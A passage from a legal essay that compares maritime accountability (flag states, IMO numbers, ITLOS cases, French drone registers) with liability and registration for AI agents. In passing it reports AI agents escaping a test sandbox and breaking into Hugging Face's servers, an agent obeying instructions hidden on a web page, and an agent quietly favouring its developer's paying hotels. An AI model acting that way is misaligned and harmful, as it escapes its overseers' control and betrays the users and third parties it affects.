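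Making the program a legal person would not be enough either, because a company is a legal person and still cannot be a naval officer. Cheema and Sarandinaki do not discuss software as a commander, but their account of responsibility suggests the same conclusion. They hold that people, not vessels, have rights and duties under the law of war, and that a human decision lies behind anything an autonomous ship does.

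The civilian rules make a similar distinction. The MASS Code lets software perform and supervise control actions, so software could do most of a master's daily work. But the Code calls for a "human master" in every mode of operation. It has a term, "agent", that covers both people and software, but does not use it for the person in charge. This choice is good evidence of what governments want for merchant ships, though it has no direct authority over Article 29.

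The ban on software commanders leaves open how little a human commander may do. Before an armed submersible goes silent for a week, an officer can set the area it may enter, the targets it may attack and when it must report. During that week the software makes every decision within those limits. The officer is still in command in the sense that the craft is following her orders, and she can change them when it next makes contact. If the craft never has to make contact, she cannot change them after launch, and her command amounts to having launched it.

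## Marks, registration and the flag state

An officer ashore can be held accountable for an uncrewed craft only if outsiders can find out whose it is. McKenzie (2020), in *International Law and Uncrewed Maritime Vehicles*, mentions one that reportedly washed up on a Scottish beach near an important submarine lane. No government claimed it, so if it had torn a fisherman's nets, he would not have known whom to ask for compensation.

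Marks and registers can identify a craft and lead to a party that has to answer for it. Some identify the craft well but hardly help anyone find that party.

### What each device does

A merchant ship has its name and port of registry on the stern and flies the flag of the state whose nationality it claims. A crew can change all three in an afternoon with paint and a new flag. The seven-digit IMO number is harder to get rid of because it belongs to the hull and stays with the ship through every sale, renaming and change of flag. International safety rules require one for passenger ships of at least 100 gross tonnage and cargo ships of at least 300, and the owner has to mark it permanently on the ship.

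An outsider who wants to know who is responsible for a ship needs its register entry, which is the flag state's record of the ship and its owner. The IMO number does not make anyone responsible.

| Device | What it tells an outsider | What happens when the ship changes flag |
|---|---|---|
| Name and port of registry | Which ship this claims to be, and where its register is | The port changes, and the name may |
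| Flag | Which state the ship claims as its own | Changes |
| Radio identity (MMSI) | Which ship is transmitting, with three digits for the flag state | Changes |
| IMO number | Which hull this is | Stays the same |
| Register entry | Who the registered owner is | The old state closes it and the new one opens another |
| Naval ensign | That a state's navy claims the ship | Does not apply while the ship is in naval service |
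| Service list | Which commissioned officers the navy has | Does not apply while the ship is in naval service |

Windward, a company that analyses shipping data, followed a group of 38 tankers over three years. In that time the ships had 182 registered owners, nearly five each, and changed their radio identities 255 times. Counting such changes requires something about each ship that stays the same, normally its IMO number. Two of the ships were also broadcasting IMO numbers other than their own, but an inspector on deck could compare the broadcast number with the one on the hull.

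A port that knew which of these tankers had spilled oil in its harbour might still have struggled to collect any money. The registered owner could be a company set up a few months earlier with no assets besides the tanker.

### What UNCLOS asks of the flag state

Article 91 of UNCLOS lets each state set the conditions for a ship's nationality and registration. It requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship but does not define the term.

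Under Article 92, a ship sails under one flag only and may not change flag during a voyage unless its ownership or registration really changes. In January 2026, those controlling the tanker Bella 1 tried to rename it Marinera and claim Russia's flag while the US Coast Guard was chasing it in the middle of the North Atlantic, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026).

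In return, Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise effective control over the ship in administrative, technical and social matters. Among other things, the state must apply its law to the master, officers and crew, have qualified surveyors inspect the ship, and hold an inquiry after a serious accident.

The flag state must also keep a register of its ships, but Article 94 lets it leave out those too small to fall under the generally accepted international regulations. A small craft can therefore have a nationality without appearing in any register. This is rarely a problem for most yachts, because someone aboard can say where they come from. An uncrewed three-metre craft with no register entry has only its marks to show where it comes from.

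### Ships without a nationality

A ship has no nationality unless a state has granted it one. Article 92 also lets other states treat a ship as stateless if it switches between two or more flags for convenience.

Under Article 110, a warship that reasonably suspects a foreign ship on the high seas of having no nationality may stop it and send an officer over by boat to check its documents. If the suspicion remains, the officer may search further. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the boarding state must pay for any loss.

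UNCLOS does not say what the boarding state may do once it confirms that the ship is stateless. Some governments hold that any state may then seize it, while others require a further legal basis, such as a treaty or a crime under their own law. Either way, there is no flag state to object. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* adds that a falsely flagged ship also loses the right of innocent passage, which Article 17 grants to "ships of all States".

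The boarding procedure relies on papers carried on board. An officer who boards an uncrewed craft may find no papers and nobody to ask for them. Marks on the hull therefore matter more than on a crewed ship, because they may be the officer's only way of finding the right register.

### The Saiga

The Saiga was a tanker with a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager, a Swiss charterer and a Ukrainian master, and it flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. In 1997 it was refuelling fishing boats off West Africa when Guinean patrol craft seized it. Guinea convicted the master of customs offences, and Saint Vincent took Guinea to the tribunal.

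In ITLOS's *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999), Guinea argued that the ship was not Vincentian because its provisional registration certificate had expired before the arrest and the permanent one came afterwards. The judges treated nationality as a question of fact, to be proved by evidence. Saint Vincent pointed to the name of its capital, "Kingstown", on the ship's stern and seal, and to the charter contract, which recorded the flag. It had also acted as the flag state throughout.

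Guinea's own conduct badly weakened its case. When its authorities charged the master, they named Saint Vincent in the summons as civilly responsible. Guinea then raised no doubt about the registration until October 1998, although it could have inspected the register at any time. The tribunal held that this was too late. The vice-president agreed in a separate opinion, which ITLOS summarised for the press. He thought it unjust to dismiss the case over a lapse in registration, because the crew and the cargo's owner would have suffered most and had no say in managing the ship.

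Guinea also argued that it need not recognise the ship's flag because there was no genuine link between the ship and Saint Vincent. The judges looked at how the genuine-link requirement was drafted. In 1956 the International Law Commission had proposed that other states should have to recognise a ship's nationality only if a genuine link existed. The states that adopted the 1958 Convention on the High Seas kept the link requirement but dropped the sentence about recognition, and UNCLOS followed the 1958 text. The tribunal concluded that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties and does not give other states a ground for challenging a registration. A state that finds a flag state neglecting its ships may report the facts, and the flag state must then investigate.

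The judges then set out the principle behind the later Heroic Idun award, that the ship, everything on it and everyone involved in its operations form one unit linked to the flag state. This is probably the fullest description of an accountable unit in maritime law. The judges derived it from the articles on the flag state's duties and on compensation for a wrongful seizure, boarding or pursuit. The duties concern masters, crews, owners and operators regardless of citizenship, and the compensation rules do not depend on the victims' nationality.

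The tribunal also made the unit more useful by letting Saint Vincent claim for the losses of the individuals involved without waiting for each of them to sue in Guinea. A state that brings a claim over a private person's injury usually has to show that the victim first tried the local courts. Guinea argued that the claim was barred because the Saiga's master had not appealed to its supreme court. The tribunal disagreed because the rights at stake, such as freedom of navigation, belonged to Saint Vincent itself, and the individuals' losses followed from the violation of those rights.

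None of this settles whether the owner in Cyprus, the manager in Scotland or the charterer in Switzerland would have paid if the Saiga itself had done damage.

### Operators in another country

Suppose a cargo ship flies Panama's flag with nobody aboard, and its master works at a remote operations centre in Manila. If a foreign navy wrongly seizes the ship and the master loses wages, Panama can probably claim on her behalf. The tribunal's phrase covers people involved in the ship's operations and does not require them to be aboard. It must include some people ashore, since the judges expressly mentioned owners and operators.

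Control is more difficult. Suppose the master, working from Manila, carelessly runs down a fishing boat. Article 94 requires Panama to assume jurisdiction over her. As Petrig explains, a flag state's law applies in full to a master aboard its ship, and as a rule no other state may enforce its law there. When the master works in a third state, Panama keeps its full powers over the ship, but its law applies to her only in exceptional cases, mainly if she is a Panamanian citizen accused of a serious offence. Panama's police cannot arrest her in Manila without the Philippines' consent, and extradition is slow and uncertain.

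A remote master therefore belongs to the unit when the flag state makes a claim, but the master's place in it is much less secure when the flag state has to control the ship. Flag states have always dealt with owners and managers abroad, but the master used to be aboard, where the flag state's law applied to at least one person with authority over the ship.

Petrig asks whether a state should grant its nationality to an uncrewed ship only if the master works on its territory. This condition is hard to reconcile with Article 91, which lets each state set its own conditions, but she finds it hard to see how a flag state could otherwise meet its duties under Article 94. It would also remove much of the commercial benefit of remote operation, since an owner could not choose the flag and the place of work separately. A milder condition would require the owner and the remote operation centre to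 accept inspections or lose the registration. Panama could then put pressure on the owner, although it still could not put the master on trial.

### How well registration works

Guinea-Bissau made the genuine-link argument again after it arrested a Panamanian tanker that had been refuelling fishing boats. ITLOS again rejected it in *The M/V "Virginia G" Case* (2014), holding that a genuine link is not a precondition for granting a ship nationality. Once a ship is registered, the flag state must exercise effective jurisdiction and control over it, and the tribunal found that Panama had done so.

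This reading lets outsiders rely on a registration without investigating the owner's connections. But if a register is lax, they can do little except complain to the state that runs it.

Governments once tried to set firmer requirements for the link between a ship and its flag state. Under the United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships, adopted in 1986, the flag state would have to ensure that its nationals had a sufficient part in either owning or crewing its ships. An owner based abroad would need a representative in the flag state who could face legal proceedings and meet the owner's responsibilities. The convention never entered into force because it did not attract the required 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage.

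Its failure left room for open registries, which accept ships whose owners and crews have little or no other connection with the flag state. Critics call them flags of convenience, but open registries can still take responsibility for their ships. The Marshall Islands, which runs one, spent years pursuing Equatorial Guinea over the Heroic Idun and won compensation for the ship's foreign crew. According to RUSI, Panama has struck hundreds of sanctioned ships off its register. A flag state that can expel a ship has some power over its owner, at least while the owner values the flag.

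Some operators of expelled ships lie about their flag. Cameroon removed 38 tankers from its register in one day, and Windward found 24 of them still broadcasting that they were Cameroonian. The group had changed flags 117 times in three years. Other operators invent the register as well. The Maritime Executive reports 22 fraudulent registries, some imitating real ones and others using the names of states that have no international register. In 2025 someone was promoting a registry for Matthew Island, an uninhabited island east of New Caledonia.

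The same article gives the latest counts:

| | End of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely flagged ships on the IMO's list | 470 | 550 | 580 |
| Tankers broadcasting the flag of a fraudulent registry | Not given | 290 | 275 |

The IMO's list of falsely flagged ships grew by 23% in half a year. Part of the growth may come from better detection, since governments have been reporting misuse of their flags more actively. The list covers roughly half a percent of the world's merchant fleet of more than 100,000 ships, but false flags are concentrated where accountability matters most. About 90% of the tankers using fraudulent registries are under Western sanctions, and many of the ships in that trade are old.

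Statelessness makes a ship more vulnerable to interdiction. Schuler's *Western Seizures Drive Sanctioned Tankers Back to Russian Registry* (2026) counted nine interdictions of stateless, sanctioned tankers in just over eight weeks. About 60 tankers then moved to Russia's flag in the first half of 2026. *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, points out that this removes the best legal ground European coastal states had for acting against them. It adds that these ships had earlier avoided the Russian flag partly so that Moscow would not be directly responsible for them.

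The threat of boarding therefore pushed some owners to find a real flag state, as the law is meant to do. That state may not control the ships, however. Registration gives other governments a state to complain to, but in this case they may not expect much of a response.

### France's register for uncrewed craft

France has had rules for civilian uncrewed craft since May 2024, but they apply only to small craft in waters under French jurisdiction, according to Pelliard and Riaz (2025), in *Le drone naval, un drone de guerre ?*. The January 2024 draft of those rules, the Council of State's *Draft decree laying down the procedures for implementing Order No 2021-1330* (2024), defines a "maritime drone" by what it carries and how much harm it could do. The craft must have no people or cargo aboard, be longer than 1 metre but shorter than 16, travel at no more than 20 knots, and have a gross tonnage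 below 100 and a kinetic energy below 300 kilojoules.

The energy limit is often the strictest. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a craft that can reach 20 knots has to weigh less than about 5.7 tonnes, while one limited to 10 knots could weigh up to about 22.7 tonnes. The drafters were evidently thinking about collisions. That is a sensible basis for a threshold, and anybody designing a register for AI agents might consider it.

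Each registered craft gets a permanently fixed plate and carries the letters DRN and its registration number on the hull. The plate matters because these craft are too small for the safety rules to require an IMO number. A national number lasts only as long as the national registration, so a buyer abroad could give the craft a new identity if the plate came off.

The draft excludes underwater gliders from the scheme because it classes them as objects that do not manoeuvre. Craft that work as part of a larger vessel also get no identity of their own. They bear the letters AXE DRN, followed by the name and home port of the ship that controls them, so a swimmer who finds one can tell whom to contact even though the craft is not itself the accountable unit.

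The French Ministry for the Ecological Transition's later draft *Order issued pursuant to Decree No 2024-461 of 22 May 2024* counts a craft as part of its parent if it is smaller than the parent, takes its commands from it and stays within five miles, or if it is on a guide wire. This settles many of the cases between a tethered craft and an independent one by control and distance rather than by place of launch. France notified the draft to the European Commission in December 2025 and may have changed it since.

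Under this draft, an owner must submit a risk analysis covering risks such as cyber-attacks, fire and loss of communications. An independent technical body checks the analysis, unless the craft is no longer than 3 metres and slower than 10 knots. A craft rated "high" risk can get only a three-month certificate, renewable once, and none if the problem is in areas such as collision rules or emergency shutdown. The owner must report serious accidents and any change to the craft's operating limits, and can lose the registration if the risk rises too far.

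Inspectors may examine the remote operations centre as well as the craft, and the centre keeps the registration certificate. French officials would thus register a craft together with the place it is controlled from, which partly addresses Petrig's concern. But they could not enter a centre in another country without that country's permission.

Pelliard and Riaz think the rules have gone too far in places. They complain that manufacturers have to fit military prototypes with safety equipment during trials, which adds expense and reduces performance, and that the compulsory operator hinders testing of fully autonomous systems. They argue that rules meant to protect a crew make little sense when there is none. This objection is fair for lifejackets but weaker for navigation lights, which protect people on other vessels.

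### Other thresholds, and the French navy's list

New Zealand, by contrast, treats uncrewed craft as ships and exempts them from the crewing rules they cannot meet, so it needs no separate category with a maximum length. The U.S. federal register of ships accepts only vessels of at least five net tons, a measure of internal volume. Pelliard and Riaz report that some American experts think craft such as the seven-metre Saildrone Explorer and the Manta T-12, which is a little over three metres long, could not meet the requirements for ships under the American flag. If those experts are right, the navigational rights that the U.S. Navy offers uncrewed systems "when flagged as a ship" may be of little use to its smallest craft, unless the Navy can flag them under its own rules.

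The French navy's *Instruction n° 72/ARM/CEMM relative aux drones maritimes militaires* of January 2025, published in the Bulletin officiel des armées, allows an uncrewed craft to be a warship under UNCLOS if it meets the conditions of Article 29 and appears on the navy's list of French warships. Its commander and crew may work remotely. The instruction seems to set out a French position, at least for the navy, although Pelliard and Riaz wrote three months later that France had not yet taken one.

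The French instruction bears on the dispute over the word "manned" because it defines a drone's crew as its commander and the personnel who operate or supervise it remotely, which is the reading that opponents of uncrewed warships reject. France, unlike the United States, is a party to UNCLOS, so its practice is more direct evidence of what the parties think the treaty means. However, the instruction is one state's internal document and gives no legal argument for its definition.

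The instruction sets its own size threshold of 100 gross tonnage. Craft below it are military drones, and those above it are autonomous ships. One officer may command several drones at once. Gliders and single-use craft belong to neither category, so France would not count an explosive boat built for one attack as a naval drone, let alone a warship. A naval vessel missing from the warship list is still a state ship and, in the navy's view, has solid immunity under Article 96.

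Listing a craft helps settle its status before an incident, much as designation does in the United States. But the circular containing the list does not appear in the armed forces' official bulletin. A foreign captain who meets a French uncrewed craft can see its marks but may have no way to check whether it is on the list.

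## The case for treating an AI agent as its deployer's tool

Few AI agents appear in any public register, so an outsider who deals with one usually has no number to look up. On one view this does no harm, because an injured outsider needs to find only the person or company that deployed the agent. The agent is then equipment, like an uncrewed craft on a cable, and the accountable unit is whoever sent it out. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Stanger and Schneier (2026) put the principle in moral terms, saying that people build machines and have to answer for them, however clever the machines become.

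The view combines two claims, and one can accept either without the other. The first is that existing law already makes somebody liable to pay. The second is that making the agent a legal person would not help and could make things worse.

### Four routes to a responsible party

Negligence is the most familiar route. Suppose a clinic lets an agent manage its appointments, nobody checks the results, and the agent cancels an urgent scan. The patient can sue the clinic for carelessness in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent. She does not have to prove anything about the software's intent.

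Many other legal rules depend on intention. Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that such rules could let people escape liability by acting through software, which has no intentions in the human sense. They propose relying instead on objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

Under product liability, if a defect in a heating agent makes it shut off a building's boilers in a frost and the pipes burst, the tenants may have a claim against the company that made the agent, even if their landlord did nothing wrong. Makers have disputed whether software is a product. Stanger and Schneier describe a suit in Florida by the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. The company sought dismissal, arguing that the chatbot's words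 were protected speech and that it provided a service, which product liability does not cover. Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument in May 2025.

Contract law covers what an agent buys and sells. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that lets software form a contract without making the software a person. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, compares the software to a pen, whose slips bind the writer. If a café's agent orders 400 litres of milk when the café needs 40, the supplier can hold the café to the order, unless perhaps the supplier could see that the order was a mistake.

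The last route treats the AI agent's acts as those of its principal, the person or company on whose behalf it acts. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a debt collector's AI agent harasses a debtor, a court could apply the same rule to the firm. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that this rule, agency law, the law on electronic contracts and the rules on whose acts count as a company's together already achieve what others expect legal personhood to achieve.

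Gervais and Nay also propose factors for when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. This would matter if a car dealer's agent gave a buyer a false mileage, because fraud normally requires a deliberate or reckless false statement and nobody at the dealership told the agent to make one. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask what a reasonable seller would have said. On either approach, the buyer's claim is against the dealer.

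### What courts have decided

Few courts have ruled on AI agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions the best-known case, in which a chatbot offered an Air Canada passenger a price the airline did not want to honour. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and made the airline pay.

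Air Canada argued in its defence that its chatbot was a separate entity, which is the kind of argument opponents of AI personhood fear. But this was a small-claims decision that binds no other court, and the chatbot only gave out information. The more recent Florida ruling let a case against a maker continue without deciding who was liable. Neither is a final judgment against a deployer over something an agent did by itself, so the tool view rests more on established doctrine than on decided AI cases.

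Some businesses accept responsibility for their AI's mistakes without a court order. Desai and Riedl mention the head of a company that uses AI to run its online sales and customer service, who honoured the wrong prices that the software had quoted to customers. xAI, by contrast, distanced itself from its chatbot Grok's output after Grok praised Hitler in 2025. The company blamed a code update that it described as independent of the model, and the apology appeared under Grok's name.

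### Legal persons and their human officeholders

Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, argues that an AI person would be new, even though the law already has many persons that are not human. Her examples, in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, range from the universitas, a corporate body in Roman law, to modern companies, Hindu idols, rivers and the waqf, an Islamic charitable endowment. For two thousand years such persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace.

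A company's directors can attend a hearing on its behalf, since it cannot attend itself. When New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, it created an office for people to speak on the river's behalf. Officeholders who neglect their duties can be removed. By contrast, an AI agent can act in the world without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human in the responsible role.

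Rajagopalan writes that legal personhood alone would provide an AI agent with "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". A caption is the heading on court papers that names the parties. A victim could sue the agent by name and win, but would have nobody to question, no money to collect and no way to make the agent stop. Rajagopalan concludes that the problem is enforcement, not legal status.

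Nobody has yet made a legal person work without human officers, though this history doesn't prove that it could never be done. Supporters of personhood therefore have to explain who would appear in court and who would pay. With a ship, the master can answer questions and the owner can be pursued for payment, even though the ship isn't a legal person.

Rajagopalan rejects personhood, but she does not think existing liability law is enough. She tests five doctrines (agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability) against three kinds of deployment. In the first, a single firm builds and deploys the agent. In the second, the developer and the deployer are separate but known. In the third, nobody can identify either of them, and all five doctrines fail because there is no one to hold responsible. She would fill the gap with registration and other rules already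 used for ships, aircraft and lorries.

### The case against AI personhood

Chesterman argues that the law treats companies as persons for convenience and human beings as persons because of their moral worth. He finds neither reason strong enough to make today's AI systems legal persons. He thinks most legal systems could do so, but none has to and all should refrain for now.

On convenience, Chesterman argues that AI systems are not comparable to companies, because a company is a group of people whose decisions can be traced to its officers and shareholders, while an AI system is an artefact that even its makers may not understand. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman replies that the maker of a self-driving car could then tell a victim to collect from the car, and the victim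 would get nothing if the car owned nothing. He would make software easier to trace, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against harm.

A legislature could give the agent its own money, as in proposals for separate AI entities. Claudio Zucca warns that owners could then split their business among many such entities and leave each with very little money, because creating one costs almost nothing (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

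The law professor Nadia Batenka argues that an AI system should have less legal personality, meaning fewer legal rights and duties, as it becomes more autonomous. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* illustrates why with two attacks on a power grid. If personhood shielded developers and grew with autonomy, a developer would be liable when its model told a user how to take down the grid, but not when a more autonomous model took it down unprompted. Developers would then have a reason to release the more autonomous model and less reason to test it. Under Batenka's proposal, the developer would still be exposed to liability for the more autonomous model.

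The case for treating an AI agent as a tool doesn't depend on whether it has moral worth. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that present neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built, and that even a conscious one would lack the right kind of consciousness for personhood. Even if they are wrong, the deployer could still be liable. A dog can suffer, and the law protects it from cruelty, but its owner still pays when it bites someone. A legislature could likewise protect AI systems from mistreatment and leave liability with their deployers.

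### Why agency law fits badly

Agency law already covers those who act on other people's behalf. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the standard American definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent consents. The relationship is also fiduciary, meaning that the agent has to put the principal's interests first.

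Software cannot legally consent to anything. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), Adrian McCullagh argues that "AI agent" is a technological label and not an accurate legal description. Because AI systems are not legal persons, they cannot owe fiduciary duties, hold property or bear responsibility themselves.

This mismatch may matter less to outsiders than to deployers. Under agency law, a principal can sometimes escape a contract by showing that the agent had no authority to make it and that the other side had no good reason to think otherwise. A person has no such defence for a tool's mistake, so an outsider may be better off if the law treats the software as a tool. But the deployer is worse off than an employer. A café can dismiss and perhaps sue a human buyer who deliberately ignores a spending limit, but it cannot recover anything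 from software that does the same.

The pen comparison is less helpful when an outsider takes over the agent. If a fraudster hides instructions on a web page and the café's agent obeys them, the café may argue that it is not bound, just as a pen's owner is not bound by what a thief signs with it. McCullagh rightly treats liability for hacked or manipulated systems as a separate issue. A court would probably have to ask who could more easily have prevented the fraud, and the pen comparison does not help answer that.

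Kolt uses agency law mainly to show what can go wrong between a user and an agent. He imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, how often it must report and whether it may delegate to other agents. The agent may know far more than the user about what it is doing, and it has to use discretion on matters the user never specified. It also might not be loyal to the user.

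Principals usually manage human agents by paying for good results, checking their work and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human could match. A sales commission would not motivate most software, and a manager cannot read 50,000 messages a day. Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to assign liability.

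The developer complicates matters further. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee 2025) argues that the company that designs an agent keeps a lasting and partly hidden influence over it, even while the agent supposedly acts for the user. Suppose a travel agent program quietly favours hotels that pay its developer. The user is formally the principal, but the program also serves the developer. Lee thinks agency law currently has no adequate way to deal with such "shadow principals", but would adapt it rather than abandon it.

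Her point complicates the view that an agent is simply its deployer's tool, because some of the agent's behaviour comes from choices the deployer neither made nor could see. Zucca adds that many AI entities may run on the same model, so one defect can cause harm through all of them at once, while the developer bears only a small fraction of the cost under current liability rules. A sensible version of the tool view therefore has to give both deployers and victims a practical way to recover money from the developer.

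### Software limits in place of legal duties

Desai and Riedl accept that agency law doesn't apply directly to software, but they don't think this leaves agents ungoverned. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look for engineering that prevents them.

Desai and Riedl's main example is the API, an interface through which one program requests data or an action from another. A manager may tell a human buyer not to spend more than $500, but the buyer can disobey and face the consequences later. If an AI agent can pay only through an interface that rejects anything above $500, it cannot overspend. They argue that such controls may be stronger than the discipline the law imposes on human agents.

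They also rely on value alignment, which means training AI systems to behave in line with human values. They think computer science can learn from law here, because current methods leave out the duties to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest. An agent that explained its plans would also let users prevent a mistake or correct it afterwards.

This reply is convincing about spending limits but less so about judgement. An interface can reject a payment of $501, but it cannot easily detect that a $400 purchase is useless. The interface also controls only agents that have to use it. Pearson recounts in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

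A legislature could also write the missing duties into a statute. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes a US Senate bill, S. 5051, that would subject consumer AI agents to non-waivable, fiduciary-style duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity. Providers would have to certify that they comply. A company would be answerable for how the software behaves, so nobody would have to decide whether software can be loyal.

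### What a deployer may delegate

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes general-purpose models from the AI systems that companies build with them. Agents usually run on such models. But Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that regulators should treat each agent as an AI system with obligations of its own, because it is more complex and works across many other systems.

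They want oversight to focus on the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates an agent's models, tools and dealings with other agents. A model that passes every test on its own may still cause trouble when three agents negotiate with one another.

On contracts, Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system that grants authority in stages according to risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. For example, an agent might reorder printer paper by itself but need a manager's approval to sign a lease, and making a will might be on the prohibited list. The list resembles the rule that only a commissioned officer can command a warship.

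A legislature adopting this scheme would also have to decide what happens when an agent signs the lease without approval. If the lease is void, the landlord bears the risk of a limit it may not have known about. If the lease is binding, the approval rule protects the deployer only to the extent that the deployer's software enforces it. The pen comparison supports holding the deployer to the lease, at least when nothing about the deal looked suspicious to the landlord.

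### Laws that rule out AI personhood

Several American states have written part of the tool view into law. Utah passed a statute in 2024 that bars government bodies in the state from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Idaho acted first, in 2022, and North Dakota followed in 2023. Tennessee appears to be the fourth. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists the Tennessee bill as passed, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* still listed it as pending in June 2026.

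More states may pass laws denying AI consciousness or personhood. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that would do this or that contain related provisions. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than "a hammer would".

The Idaho provision, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". It preserves the status of companies and other bodies that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. The provision prevents a company from arguing in Idaho that its agent is a legal person and should be the defendant, but it does not identify who the defendant should be. It also does not appear to stop the state from registering agents without making them persons.

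The Regulatory Review objects that such laws are premature and close the issue permanently, but a legislature can repeal its own statute. The objection is stronger against bills that also declare AI incapable of consciousness, because a vote can't settle that question. A state that only wants to stop companies from avoiding responsibility by blaming their software doesn't need to take a position on consciousness.

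### When nobody can foresee the harm or find the deployer

A victim may go without a remedy when the deployer took every sensible precaution. Pearson cites the law professor David Vladeck, who predicted occasional accidents that nobody could fairly blame on a defect in design, manufacture or programming. A developer may also claim that nobody could have foreseen the particular chain of events.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not whether it could have predicted each step. A company that gives an agent access to its payroll can foresee wrong payments, even if it could not have predicted that a misspelt surname would cause them.

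Strict liability goes further and makes a party pay without proof of carelessness, as the law often does for people who keep dangerous animals. For agents, it would remove the argument about whether the deployer could have foreseen the harm, though the victim would still have to show that the agent caused it. Careful deployers would sometimes pay for accidents they could not have prevented, so they would need insurance, and some useful agents might become too expensive to run. That seems reasonable for agents that can move large sums or control machinery, but harder to justify for one that books restaurant tables.

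None of this helps if nobody can find the deployer. In the Hugging Face break-in, the deployer was easy to find because OpenAI had both made the agents and was running them. California has since sued the company. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, accepts that corporate liability can deal with such a case but argues that it does not cover agents with no owner.

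Pearson describes several ways this can happen. The person who set up an agent may die or disappear, or may live in a country whose courts will not help. A shell company with no money may own it. One agent may create another, which creates a third, until nobody can connect the last one to a human decision. Some people also release agents deliberately. Strict liability does not help an injured person who cannot identify the defendant, and it helps little if the defendant has no money.

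Supporters of the tool view can respond that the law should place duties on hosts, the companies that supply agents with computing power, access to models or payment services. An agent without an owner still has to run on somebody's machine. A statute could require hosts to check who their customers are, to cut off an agent after a credible complaint, and to pay for the later damage if they ignore the complaint. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes something similar. An agent that has lost its principal would lose its credential through expiry or failure to check in, and participating services would then refuse to deal with it.

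Such duties would catch many abandoned agents but not the most determined operators. Pearson points out that some agents run on privately owned hardware, that credentials can be stolen and that some providers will not comply. Cutting off an agent also does not compensate people it has already harmed. In Britain, motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, without treating the car as a person. Deployers and hosts could pay into a similar fund for agents.

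Hosts would also need a reliable way to tell which agent belongs to which customer. A company running a million agents for thousands of customers could not act on a complaint about "an AI agent" any more than a harbourmaster could act on a complaint about "a ship". The tool view therefore probably requires some means of identifying agents, though not AI personhood.

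## The case for registering AI agents without making them persons

A hosting company could act on a complaint about an AI agent if the agent carried a number and a register linked that number to a responsible person or company. Supporters of registration want every agent that does anything important to be registered this way. The agent would then be an accountable unit, as a ship is. It would still own nothing and have no rights, and someone else would pay for any harm it did.

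Suppose a florist's buying agent orders €9,000 of tulips from a grower it has never dealt with. The grower wants to know that somebody is responsible for the order, and whom to sue if nobody pays. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the florist is liable, but the grower still has to find the florist.

### From identifiers to registers

Much of this thinking goes back to Alan Chan and colleagues, who had proposed identifiers for AI agents by 2024. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) widened their idea to shared systems and protocols outside the agents. Training an agent to behave well does not assure outsiders that anyone will hold a human accountable when a user tells it to break the law. Chan and colleagues suggest tying agents to users through existing login systems such as OpenID, which lets people sign in to many websites with one account.

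An identifier may show only that a particular agent took part in something. Likewise, a ship's IMO number identifies its hull without making anyone responsible for it. The later proposals therefore add a register entry that names or leads to a responsible party.

### Werbach's three tiers

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) models the registration of AI agents on company registration. A company comes into existence when the registrar enters it in the register, and an entry for an agent would likewise create a new kind of legal object. The scheme has three tiers, and deployers who accept more duties get more in return.

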